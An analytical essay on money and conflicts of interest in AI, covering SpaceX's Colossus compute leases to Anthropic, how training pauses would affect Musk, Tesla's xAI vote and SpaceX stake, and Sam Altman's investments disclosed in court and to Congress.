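SpaceX's best-known data centres are Colossus and Colossus II in Memphis, Tennessee, which it acquired with xAI. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus's computing capacity, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), traces what happened to the deal afterwards through both companies' filings.

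By 12 June, when SpaceX issued its final prospectus, the deal covered about 325,000 chips across both sites. The fee was to be $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, reduced for the first two months, or roughly $45 billion over three years.

In September, Reuters reported a much larger total of $84.5 billion, from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The version Anthropic published on 26 October gave $120.5 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). These totals most likely describe the same arrangement as it grew, since Anthropic and SpaceX kept signing and amending agreements from May to October. The monthly fee also grew, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026.

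Anthropic will pay at most $120.5 billion, and only if both sides let the agreements run into 2029. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period, which lasts until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The earliest possible endings therefore fall between April and June 2027, depending on the exact days. Even if both agreements ran at the full rate from December until the end of June, Anthropic would owe less than $22 billion, under a fifth of the maximum.

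The SpaceX leases are easier for Anthropic to cancel than most of its big computing contracts. Infobae noted that its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, and that Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. If a pause left Anthropic with more computing power than it needed, the SpaceX leases would be among the few bills it could stop paying. SpaceX is therefore more exposed to a long pause than Anthropic's other big suppliers.

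Even without a pause, new capacity could lead Anthropic to drop computing it rents by the month, because a company will first use the capacity it has already paid for. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, published by Cape Fear Advisors in July, cited up to two gigawatts of AMD chips, half of them due in the first half of 2027, and another 401 megawatts that Anthropic had leased from the data-centre company TeraWulf.

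The two sides' expectations are less certain. On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, the SpaceX contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. A week later he told a New York Times conference that Anthropic was extremely likely to keep renting and would most probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. That would be more than four times the total capacity SpaceX hoped to have running at the end of October. Anthropic has not announced such an order, and Musk had an interest in persuading SpaceX's shareholders that it would come.

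### How much SpaceX depends on the rent

SpaceX took in $14.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 34.5 percent of it came from one customer, which its quarterly report called only "Customer B". Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to Business Today. Customer B's share was $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. This supports Bloomberg's report because it falls between the monthly fee that SpaceX and Anthropic agreed on in the spring and the one that applies from December.

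The AI unit, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the quarter. If everything Customer B bought came from that unit, Customer B supplied two thirds of the unit's revenue.

The unit's results improved quickly as the rent came in. It had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter and $1.26 billion in the second, according to Fortune (2026), and then operating income of $431 million in the third. Growing use of Grok and the purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also helped. Without Customer B's $5.03 billion, and with costs unchanged, the unit would have had an operating loss of about $4.6 billion in the third quarter.

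Google, which like Anthropic competes with Grok, also rents computing capacity from SpaceX. It agreed in June to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, or about $30 billion in total. It can cancel after 31 December 2026. The developer Reflection AI rents capacity too, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), which described SpaceX's AI unit as closer to a cloud provider than an AI lab.

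Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue should fall even as its payments rise. Kutgun Maral, an analyst at Evercore ISI, calculated that $3.1 billion a month would be 25 to 28 percent of the revenue SpaceX expects in the first quarter of 2027, according to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*. Maral saw no near-term risk to this revenue, because Anthropic is short of computing power and has plenty of cash.

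The rent also helps SpaceX pay for equipment and construction, on which it spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter and planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth. The investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown estimated in *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* that SpaceX would need to raise more cash within six months. If its largest tenant left during that time, SpaceX could lose more than the rent, since lenders and investors might ask for better terms or withhold funding.

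How much SpaceX would lose if a computing customer left depends on how soon it could find another. On 29 May the securities regulator asked whether SpaceX had considered filing its Anthropic agreements in full, as a company must for an ordinary contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that its business did not depend on the agreements to that extent. They said either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and the capacity could "easily be redeployed" to other customers or to SpaceX's own models.

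That reply supported SpaceX's case for not publishing the contracts, and the company sent it before the fee more than doubled. Other signs suggest the reply is roughly right for now. Hargreaves Lansdown described computing power as scarce and rental rates as rising. Google's fee works out to about $8,400 a month for each chip, against about $3,800 under Anthropic's June terms. Google may be getting better chips, but the higher price doesn't suggest a glut.

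Musk expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts of computing capacity running by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 at the end of September. As SpaceX adds capacity, a customer as large as Anthropic will become harder to replace.

### Can SpaceX take the computing power back?

Musk said in May 2026 that SpaceX may "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. If the lease contains such a right, Musk, who heads one AI developer, can force a rival to slow down on safety grounds and decide for himself when those grounds are good enough.

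There is no public sign of the right in the contract. SpaceX has not filed the agreements, but the prospectus of 20 May describes them. The passage, copied out by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), lists a monthly fee, an end date and a right for either party to leave on 90 days' notice, and does not mention harm. The terms that Infobae and Cape Fear Advisors took from Anthropic's prospectus do not include the right either. The full contracts could still contain it, or Musk could have been describing how he meant to use the ordinary right to cancel.

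On 28 May Musk gave another account on X. He wrote that the Colossus agreement was a 180-day lease, not a multi-year commitment by SpaceX, and that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice after the 180 days. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* pointed out that the prospectus did not mention a six-month lease.

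The accounts are closer than they look. In its final prospectus two weeks later, SpaceX described an initial period of three months followed by 90 days' notice, so no one could leave for about 180 days. If Musk meant his wording exactly, the 90 days are added to that, for a total of nine months. The later amendments have replaced both versions.

In the same posts, Musk also gave a commercial reason for wanting the capacity back, unrelated to harm to humanity. He said SpaceX might need it if computing power became very tight, though he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, SpaceX can send notice without giving a reason, even if its motive is to slow a competitor down.

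A special right to reclaim would add something only before those dates, or if it took effect in less than 90 days. That speed would matter a great deal in a real emergency, since a model can do a lot of damage in three months, but someone who only wanted to hurt a competitor could probably wait.

Musk therefore has real but limited power over Anthropic. Anthropic has other suppliers, but he can take away part of its computing capacity while it has little to spare. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a shortage would threaten its ability to train and offer its models. Withdrawing the capacity would cost SpaceX up to $3.1 billion a month until it found another use for the chips.

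### Three pauses

The formula from the previous section, applied to these figures, gives a rough idea of how Musk would fare if Tesla, SpaceX or Anthropic paused. His stakes of 43 percent in SpaceX and 20 percent in Tesla are estimates from the filings and press reports. The losses from each pause and the amounts that reach another company are assumptions chosen to be easy to follow. The calculation also assumes that Musk owns no part of Anthropic.

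| Pause | Assumed effects on the companies | Musk's change on Tesla | Musk's change on SpaceX | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla stops its AI work | Tesla loses $100bn, SpaceX gains $10bn | −$20.0bn | +$4.3bn | −$15.7bn |
| SpaceX stops training Grok | SpaceX loses $25bn on Grok and earns $2.5bn by renting out the chips | none | −$9.7bn | −$9.7bn |
| Anthropic stops training and keeps renting | SpaceX gains $5bn from Anthropic's lost business | none | +$2.2bn | +$2.2bn |
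| Anthropic ends its leases, SpaceX finds a tenant in one month | SpaceX gains $5bn and loses $3.1bn in rent | none | +$0.8bn | +$0.8bn |
| Anthropic ends its leases, the chips stand idle for six months | SpaceX gains $5bn and loses $18.6bn in rent | none | −$5.8bn | −$5.8bn |

**Tesla stops its AI work.** Musk breaks even if SpaceX gains 47 cents for every dollar that Tesla loses. That seems unlikely, because a customer who gives up on a self-driving Tesla will look at another carmaker or robotaxi company, and SpaceX sells neither cars nor robots. The table uses 10 cents, to allow for engineers and chips that might move to SpaceX. At that rate Musk loses almost $16 billion, not counting any harm to the Terafab or his pay award.

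Musk could profit if Tesla halts a project that SpaceX then takes over. Suppose the two companies had planned to build an AI agent together, Tesla stopped, and SpaceX finished it alone with the same engineers. SpaceX might then gain most of the value Tesla gave up, well over the 47 percent Musk needs to break even. If his options are left out, he owns only 15 percent of Tesla, and the break-even falls to 35 percent. His holdings therefore give him a reason to keep Tesla's cars and robots going, but a weaker reason to protect AI work that SpaceX could do instead. Halting that AI work at Tesla would not make anyone safer if SpaceX continued it.

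If SpaceX stopped training Grok, Musk would come out ahead through his Tesla shares only if Tesla gained more than $2 for every dollar SpaceX lost, and a gain that large can be ruled out. A gain from rent is much more plausible, because other developers want to hire the chips used to train Grok and SpaceX could lease them out during a pause.

There is good evidence that Musk thinks about chips in this way. The New York Times reported, according to a summary by IBTimes UK, that in August 2026 he temporarily renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" and told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told the newspaper that renting out computing power currently makes SpaceX much more money than Grok. SpaceX has also wound down some of its own AI projects. It ended its AI companions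 in September and broke up the 60-person team behind Grok's image and video generator in November, though the product continues.

If a three-month pause freed 100,000 chips, SpaceX would take in $2.5 billion by renting them out at Google's rate. This optimistically assumes that a tenant would sign up for only three months and could start at once. If the pause cost Grok less than that $2.5 billion, SpaceX would profit from pausing.

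The table uses a much larger loss for Grok, a tenth of the $250 billion at which the February deal reportedly valued xAI. That would be reasonable if investors are paying for Musk's prediction that SpaceX can take the lead in AI, but too large if they now see SpaceX mainly as a company that leases out computing capacity. Nobody outside the company can say confidently which loss is more accurate, so it is unclear whether a Grok pause would cost Musk a lot or almost nothing.

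If SpaceX covered the cost of pausing its own training by renting the chips to Anthropic or Google, the pause might do little for safety. The training would continue elsewhere, probably at a company with a more capable model. The danger would fall only if the tenant were more careful than SpaceX or used the chips to serve customers rather than train models.

**If Anthropic stops training**, Musk loses nothing directly. The effect on him depends on how much business SpaceX gains and whether it keeps Anthropic's rent. The rent looks safe in the short run, because Anthropic cannot give notice before January 2027 and, being short of computing power, could probably use the freed chips to serve its customers.

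If the pause lowers Anthropic's value of about $2 trillion by 5 percent, the company loses $100 billion. If SpaceX gains 5 percent of that, the share used in the table, Musk gains about $2 billion. This share is low because OpenAI and Google are better placed than Grok to win Anthropic's customers. If SpaceX gained 20 percent instead, Musk would gain $8.6 billion.

**Anthropic ends its leases.** A pause that lasted many months or scared customers away might leave Anthropic with chips it could not use. It would then have good reason to cancel with SpaceX first, since it cannot easily cancel with its other suppliers. Whether Musk gains or loses would depend on how long SpaceX's chips stood idle. He would break even if SpaceX replaced the rent in about seven weeks, assuming $5 billion of diverted business, or in six and a half months, assuming $20 billion. These estimates slightly overstate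 the loss because they treat all the rent as profit, although idle chips use less electricity.

If a new tenant paid 30 percent less than Anthropic for two years, SpaceX would lose $22 billion, more than it would lose if the chips sat idle for six months. SpaceX could also use the chips for Grok, but Grok probably couldn't make good use of all of them, since xAI reportedly used less than half of Colossus before the merger.

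Musk would therefore benefit most from an Anthropic pause that stopped its next model while its lease payments continued. He would do worst if the pause lasted so long that Anthropic no longer needed its leased computing capacity in Memphis. If Anthropic does order another 10 gigawatts, he will benefit even more from its growth, because he would then stand to lose more in rent than Grok could plausibly gain in customers.

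In a joint pause, Grok would have to stop as well. If Anthropic and Google both kept their leases to serve their users, SpaceX would still collect about $4 billion a month, and Musk would lose mainly on Grok. If both cancelled, SpaceX would lose $24 billion over six months and Musk more than $10 billion. The financial effect on him would therefore depend largely on whether the pause covered only training or also the use of existing models.

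## Tesla's 2025 shareholder vote on investing in xAI, and what followed

If Tesla stops some of its AI work and SpaceX benefits, Musk recovers part of his loss through his SpaceX shares. Tesla's other shareholders recover something only if they or Tesla own part of SpaceX. In November 2025, when xAI was still a separate private company, Tesla shareholders voted on whether Tesla should buy a stake in it.

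### The proposal and the arguments

In July 2025, Musk wrote that Tesla would have invested in xAI long ago if the decision had been his, according to Molla's *Tesla shareholders support Musk much more than Musk’s xAI*. Tesla said the same month that it had received several shareholder proposals on the subject, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Tesla To Include Shareholder Proposal On xAI Investment In Proxy*.

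Shareholder Stephen Hawk submitted the proposal that reached the ballot. The Deep Dive's *Tesla To Vote On Proposal To Invest In xAI* reports that he said he had owned at least $2,000 of Tesla stock for at least three years. That is the smallest holding that entitles a shareholder to put an item on the agenda at Tesla, a company worth more than $1 trillion.

Hawk asked the board to authorise an investment in xAI and left the amount and form to the directors. The vote was advisory, so the board could decide whether to invest regardless of the result.

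Hawk's full statement appears in *Board Authorization of an Investment in xAI at Tesla Motors*, an entry in the shareholder resolution database of PRI, an investor network. He pointed out that Tesla already offered Grok in its cars and argued that the two companies could do more together on self-driving, robots and energy. He said a stake would secure Tesla's access to xAI's technology and staff and might also earn a good return. After the vote, Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas called the result a missed opportunity and wrote that investors did not understand how important xAI was to Tesla.

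Opponents thought Tesla's shareholders would be rescuing xAI. Electrek (2025), a news site sharply critical of Musk, called the idea a bailout and accused him of starting xAI to compete with Tesla and of diverting Tesla's resources for his own benefit. A shareholder lawsuit over xAI also alleges a breach of duty. SpaceX, then private, had put $2 billion into xAI earlier in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders to Vote on xAI Investment in November* (2025).

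Tesla's board made no recommendation on how to vote. Molla said the board wanted to avoid a related-party conflict, since Musk ran both companies. The board also had little basis for a recommendation. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, told The Wall Street Journal that the directors had not examined xAI's finances or done the other checks an investment would require. Shareholders voted without a price, an amount or the board's opinion of xAI.

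Large investors often pay a proxy adviser, a firm that studies ballot items and recommends how to vote. Glass Lewis, one of the biggest of these firms, recommended in its *Proxy Paper* (2025) that shareholders vote against the xAI proposal because it was "not a matter that should be determined by shareholders". Since this objection was about who should decide, an investor who agreed with it could vote no and still hope that the board would invest.

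Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street were the largest fund managers on Glass Lewis's list of Tesla's owners, and together they held about 17 percent of the company. The published totals do not show how any of them voted.

### Four ways to count the same votes

Tesla reported about 1.06 billion votes for the proposal, 916 million against and 473 million abstentions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025). No other item at the meeting drew even half as many abstentions. The percentage in favour depends on which shares go into the total:

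| Shares in the total | Size of the total | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against only | 1.98bn | 54% | 46% | left out |
| The same, plus abstentions | 2.45bn | 43% | 37% | 19% |
| The same, plus other shares at the meeting | about 2.78bn | 38% | 33% | 17% |
| All Tesla shares | 3.33bn | 32% | 28% | 14% |

The second row gives the official result, because abstentions generally count as votes against under Tesla's bylaws. The proposal therefore failed, although it received more votes for than against. PRI's database uses the first row and gives 53.61 percent in favour.

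The third row matches the figures that Molla reported, which add up to only 88 percent. They imply a total of about 2.78 billion shares, some 330 million more than the votes and abstentions combined. The extra shares are probably *broker non-votes*. When a client gives no instructions, a US broker may vote the client's shares on a routine matter such as the choice of auditor, but not on a proposal like this one. The shares then count as present at the meeting but not as votes on the proposal.

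The result could be expressed as many different percentages, and later accounts misrepresented it in both directions. Electrek wrote in 2026 that Tesla's shareholders had voted to approve a $2 billion investment in an AI company, but they had not approved it, and the proposal mentioned no sum. The Deep Dive reported in the headline of *Tesla Doubles Down On xAI With $2B Investment* that shareholders had said no, which is correct under the bylaws but omits that votes for the proposal exceeded votes against it by about 140 million.

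The last row would matter in a merger of Tesla and SpaceX, which would need votes from a majority of all Tesla's outstanding shares, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tesla board chair says no merger deal yet with SpaceX*. The xAI proposal received far fewer votes than that.

### How Musk's own shares affect the reading

Tesla's totals include whatever votes Musk cast and do not show what they were. Glass Lewis listed him with 15.32 percent of the company, or about 509 million shares. That figure probably includes 96 million restricted shares from an interim pay award, which would leave him about 413 million ordinary ones. Support among everyone else changes a great deal with what he did with them:

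| What Musk did with 413 million shares | Others in favour, abstentions left out | Others in favour, abstentions counted against |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for | 41% | 32% |
| Did not vote | 54% | 43% |
| Abstained | 54% | 52% |

Musk's July post suggests that he would have voted for the proposal, but he had an obvious conflict of interest and may have preferred to stay out, as the board did. If he abstained, his shares would account for most of the abstentions, and a narrow majority of the other shareholders would have backed the investment even under the bylaws. That would explain why this item drew so many more abstentions than the rest, but many investors may instead have abstained because they felt they could not judge an investment with no price. The vote is therefore poor evidence of what Tesla's independent shareholders wanted.

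The vote is somewhat better evidence that shareholders did not treat the proposal as a test of loyalty to Musk. At the same meeting, about 75 percent of votes supported his pay award, worth up to $1 trillion, which Glass Lewis had also opposed. Many shareholders who wanted to keep him at Tesla were evidently unsure about tying the company to xAI.

Even a shareholder who feared that Musk would favour xAI over Tesla could reasonably have voted either way. If Tesla owned part of xAI, it would recover some of whatever it lost to xAI, but buying the shares would also give xAI more money to compete against Tesla.

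None of this was about a pause in AI training. Hawk's statement presented xAI as a way for Tesla to keep its competitive edge in AI and did not mention safety risks or slowing down. A shareholder could have voted for or against the investment regardless of whether they wanted both companies to stop training for six months.

### How Tesla came to own SpaceX shares

After the vote, Tesla said it would consider its next steps in light of the result, including the high number of abstentions. On 16 January 2026, ten weeks after the meeting, it agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI.

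Tesla said it was investing on market terms, consistent with those that other investors in the same funding round had already accepted. The Deep Dive saw the deal as tying Tesla more closely to the story about self-driving and robots that supported its valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Hawk had made much the same strategic case.

The board did not need shareholders' permission to invest in xAI. Under Tesla's policy, the audit committee, a group of directors, reviews related-party transactions and can approve or reject them. Tesla said in an amended annual report that the committee considers whether the terms are at least as good for Tesla as those an unconnected company would generally offer, and how large the insider's interest is.

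Comparing Tesla's terms with those of outside investors is a sensible way to guard against overpaying. It is little help in judging how a deal might affect a later decision to halt work at Tesla, because paying a fair price for xAI shares would not change Musk's much larger holding or his reasons to favour it.

According to the same report, several directors, or funds connected to them, had invested in companies that other Tesla directors founded or run, or that do business with Tesla. That passage does not name the companies. The board concluded that the investments were too small to impair anyone's judgment, and it counted every director as independent except Musk and his brother Kimbal.

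SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February, before Tesla had completed its purchase of xAI shares. The deal converted Tesla's right to buy xAI preferred shares into a right to buy SpaceX Class A shares. US antitrust clearance followed in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026), and Tesla completed the purchase on 12 March. Tesla's shareholders had considered an investment in xAI itself, but Tesla now held shares in xAI's owner, a rocket and satellite company.

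### A small stake that moves Tesla's profits

Tesla's first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), valued the shares at $2.002 billion and described them as less than 1 percent of SpaceX. At the merger's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a $2 billion stake is 0.16 percent of the company. Tesla's percentage fell very slightly when SpaceX sold new shares in June. Tesla has only about 0.035 percent of the votes, because Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each.

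The merger also reduced Tesla's financial stake in Grok. It reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion. At that valuation, Tesla's money would have bought about 0.8 percent of xAI, so a $1 billion gain at xAI would have been worth $8 million to Tesla. After the merger, the same gain is worth $1.6 million. In return, Tesla got a share of the rocket and satellite business, which may be the better investment but does less to offset any AI business that Tesla loses to Grok.

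SpaceX's listing raised the value of Tesla's stake by half. Akrostec's *Catalyst event* (2026) reports that Tesla recorded a gain of $1.005 billion on the stake in the second quarter, and puts its value at about $3 billion at the end of June. The stake's market value may have been somewhat higher, because Tesla applied a discount that the accounting analyst Usvyatsky called unusual in *Tesla's Investment in SpaceX* (2026).

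After Tesla's second-quarter results, the investment platform INDmoney noted that SpaceX's shares had fallen more than 40 percent from their peak, and warned that Tesla might have to record a loss on its SpaceX stake in the third quarter. In October SpaceX was worth $2 trillion, at which Tesla's stake would again have been worth about $3 billion.

These swings show up in Tesla's profits because of an accounting choice. Tesla's stake in SpaceX is under 1 percent, which normally wouldn't give it significant influence. Under accounting rules, though, Tesla is presumed to have that influence because the same person runs both companies. Tesla then chose to report the stake at its current value each quarter and include every rise or fall in its profit or loss.

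The effect can be large in a weak quarter. Tesla's operating income fell 57 percent to $398 million in the second quarter. INDmoney calculated that Tesla's net income would have been about $351 million without the SpaceX gain, down roughly 70 percent from a year earlier. If SpaceX paused its AI work and its shares fell by 10 percent, Tesla would record a loss of about $300 million, enough to wipe out most of the net income in a quarter like that one. The loss would still be trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion, at most around 0.03 percent of its value.

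If SpaceX paused Grok, Tesla could lose more from battery sales than from its stake in SpaceX. If the pause cost SpaceX $25 billion, as in the previous section's example, Tesla's stake would lose about $40 million. Tesla made a gross profit of about $145 million on the batteries it sold to xAI in 2025, so losing a year of those orders would cost it more than three times as much. Tesla might not lose any orders if the pause covered only training and SpaceX kept building data centres.

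### Who gets money back if Tesla pauses

Suppose a halt at Tesla reduces the company's value by $10 billion. Musk owns about 20 percent of Tesla, counting his options, so he loses $2 billion and the other shareholders lose $8 billion. What each side gets back depends on how much of Tesla's loss SpaceX picks up:

| SpaceX's gain | Musk gets back | Musk's total | Other Tesla shareholders get back | Their total |
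|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn (10% diversion) | $430m | −$1.57bn | $1.3m | −$8.0bn |
| $5bn (50% diversion) | $2.15bn | +$0.15bn | $6.4m | −$8.0bn |

If 10 percent of what Tesla loses goes to SpaceX, Musk's 43 percent stake in SpaceX gives him back about 21 cents of each dollar he loses. Tesla's other shareholders, who own four fifths of Tesla, benefit through Tesla's own 0.16 percent stake in SpaceX. They recover less than a fiftieth of a cent per dollar lost, so Musk recovers more than 1,300 times as much per dollar as they do.

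In the second row, Musk's interests conflict with those of Tesla's other shareholders. Diversion that high is plausible mainly when SpaceX finishes AI software that Tesla has given up. Musk would then come out slightly ahead, while the other shareholders would lose 80 cents for every dollar Tesla lost, so they would have good reason to ask who had decided on the halt and whether the danger was real. The halt might still be right, but Tesla's stake in SpaceX is far too small for them not to care where the work goes.

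The investment gave Tesla's shareholders almost no protection against Musk moving business from Tesla to SpaceX. To collect even 10 cents of each dollar that SpaceX gained, Tesla would have needed 10 percent of SpaceX, which would have cost $125 billion at the merger valuation. Tesla had only $44.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March, and it expected to spend more than $25 billion on factories, computing and other equipment in 2026. The investment made sense, if at all, as a bet on SpaceX's success or as a way to work more closely with xAI.

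Some Tesla shareholders are better protected because they also own shares in SpaceX, which anyone has been able to buy on the stock exchange since June. A fund that owned 1 percent of each company would recover the full 10 cents on the dollar in the first row. It would profit from moving business out of Tesla only if SpaceX gained more than Tesla lost, whereas Musk needs SpaceX to gain only 47 cents for each dollar Tesla loses. Shareholders who own Tesla but not SpaceX have the most to lose from a conflicted halt.

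## Altman's outside investments, from court and congressional records

Sam Altman runs OpenAI but owns no shares in it directly, whereas Elon Musk owns large parts of the companies he runs, so a halt at either could cost him billions. Altman's money is in startups, several of which sell to OpenAI, buy from it or have asked it to invest. Most of the amounts became public only in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business went to trial in Oakland, California. The case ended because Musk had sued too late, as National Law Review noted, so the court never decided whether Altman's dealings were proper.

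### The list shown in court

On 12 May Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. It gave values for 31 December 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported these:

| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7bn |
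| Stripe | Payment software | $633m |
| Retro Biosciences | Drugs against ageing | $258m |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2m |
| Reddit | Online forums | Sold by the end of 2025 |

The other four were Lattice (software for managing staff), Humane (AI devices), Software Applications (AI software) and Formation Bio (drug development). The three largest stakes total about $2.6 billion, nearly two thirds of it in Helion. None of those three companies is publicly traded, so the values are estimates, usually based on the price investors last paid for shares.

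Altman has stakes in hundreds of startups, most of which he bought while running the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a reprint of an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. In June, the Journal identified more than 80 of the companies and found that at least ten had deals with OpenAI or were discussing them, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational summary in Chinese. The nine companies that came up in court are therefore a minimum.

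Four better-known interests were not on the list. Altman helped start Merge Labs, which is developing a link between brains and computers, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was investing in the company. He sits on its board, but his spokesperson said he owns no equity. Altman's family also has a stake in the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which his husband invested through Hydrazine, now the couple's family office. OpenAI has announced no deal with Stoke, but in the summer of 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy it or take control of it, and that the two companies build data centres in space.

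People close to OpenAI said in December that those talks were no longer active. In February 2026 Altman called space data centres "ridiculous" at a summit in New Delhi, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). But the two companies kept discussing a rocket-launch agreement that year, and Altman still wanted one.

The other two are Oklo and Tools for Humanity. Oklo develops small nuclear reactors, and Altman chaired its board until April 2025. It hopes to sell electricity to data centres, so its prospects depend on AI in much the same way as Helion's. Tools for Humanity, which Altman co-founded, scans people's irises so that they can prove online that they are human.

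### Helion

Helion is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Nobody has yet done this commercially. Altman first invested in 2014 or 2015 (accounts differ), became chairman in 2015, and put in $375 million in 2021, his largest investment at the time. According to GeekWire, he confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of the company.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement on future electricity. OpenAI has never bought or received power from Helion, and Altman described the agreement as a way to have the opportunity to do so later.

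Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the potential deal had worried her because Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were both investors in a company that had no product yet. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported the testimony and noted that Musk's lawyers also represented Zilis.

Altman joined a Helion funding round, announced in January 2025, that valued the company at $5.4 billion. He also asked the Japanese investment company SoftBank to take part while it was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank invested, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally, which surprised some of his staff.

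Helion had said that in 2024 its test machine, Polaris, would produce more electricity than it consumed, but it missed that date. It later began running short of cash and planned a funding round of about $1 billion. Altman proposed that OpenAI lead the round with roughly $500 million, at a valuation of about $35 billion. His stake would then have been worth more than $10 billion on paper, up from $1.65 billion. Some OpenAI employees doubted the technology would work. Some also stayed out of a chat channel about the investment because they feared their messages could end up in court.

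OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but signed an agreement for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of its electricity by 2035, as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, saying it was difficult to serve on both companies' boards while they explored working together at scale. In court, he said he knew of an agreement from that month but was not familiar with its details.

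A right to buy electricity that doesn't exist yet may cost OpenAI little, but the contract was immediately valuable to Helion because Helion cited it when asking investors for money. In April, Helion hoped to raise $250 million. On 4 June, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion. Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, led the round. Helion did not name OpenAI or Altman among the investors.

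If OpenAI's contract accounted for a tenth of the $10 billion rise in Helion's valuation since 2025, it made Altman about $300 million richer on paper. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the contract contributed. Several investors without Thrive's close ties to OpenAI also joined the round, which suggests the price was not just a favour to Altman.

Wallstreetcn put Altman's stake in Helion after the round at no less than $4.1 billion. A third of the company would be worth $5.2 billion, but the 2025 figures suggest he owned slightly less than that, and the new shares reduced his percentage a little. His stake is therefore most likely worth about $4.6 billion, though he could not easily sell it for that much because Helion is private and has no revenue.

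### Reddit and Cerebras

Altman was Reddit's third-largest shareholder before it listed in March 2024, owning 8.7 percent of the company (Robison, 2024, *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*). His shares were worth more than $600 million on the first day of trading. That May, Reddit agreed to supply its users' posts to OpenAI for ChatGPT and other products. Reddit's share price was up 13.7 percent the next morning (Counts and Ghaffary, 2024). If Altman's stake was still worth about $600 million before the deal, it gained roughly $80 million in value overnight.

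GeekWire put the value of the data deal at $200 million. Altman took part in the negotiations. He told the court that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that OpenAI's board had asked him to participate because he knew the most about the matter.

Altman's Reddit stake reached about $1.4 billion in October 2024 (Confino, 2024, *Sam Altman's decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion*). He had sold it by the end of 2025, so it no longer gives him any interest in whether OpenAI pauses, although press accounts still list it among his holdings.

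Altman holds a far smaller stake in Cerebras, which has a far larger order from OpenAI. The two companies announced a partnership worth more than $10 billion in January 2026. According to Oninvest, OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion, obtained the right to buy hardware until 2030, and received warrants to buy Cerebras shares at a set price. In April The Information reported that OpenAI would spend more than $20 billion on Cerebras chips and receive an equity stake.

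Cerebras listed its shares in May, after Altman praised its chips in a promotional video for the listing. Oninvest said the listing made him tens of millions of dollars. Wallstreetcn said his shares had risen more than sixfold since December, which would make his $3.2 million stake worth at least $19 million, roughly in line with Oninvest's account. The Cerebras stake would still be worth less than half a percent of his Helion shares.

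Altman's share of a supplier is a better guide to his interests than the size of the supplier's contract. His share would also affect what OpenAI had to disclose if it were a public company. The federal rule on related-party transactions has a ten percent threshold. Altman's third of Helion is well above it, but his 8.7 percent of Reddit was below it, so the rule might not have covered a deal with Reddit even though his stake was worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

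### What Congress and the states asked, and the replies

Four days before Altman testified, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about possible conflicts of interest. Its chairman, the Republican James Comer, said the committee wanted to ensure that nobody used money donated to a charity to inflate the value of companies in which the charity's executives had stakes. The letter cited the proposed Helion investment.

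The committee asked for two things by 22 May:

- a briefing from a senior OpenAI officer on how the company identifies and prevents conflicts of interest
- all documents since 2015 about the board's audit committee and about its conflict policies for directors and officers.

The letter contains no request for a list of Altman's investments and nothing about decisions to halt AI work. Its account of the Helion proposal comes from the Journal's April article, so the letter is not independent evidence that the proposal happened as described.

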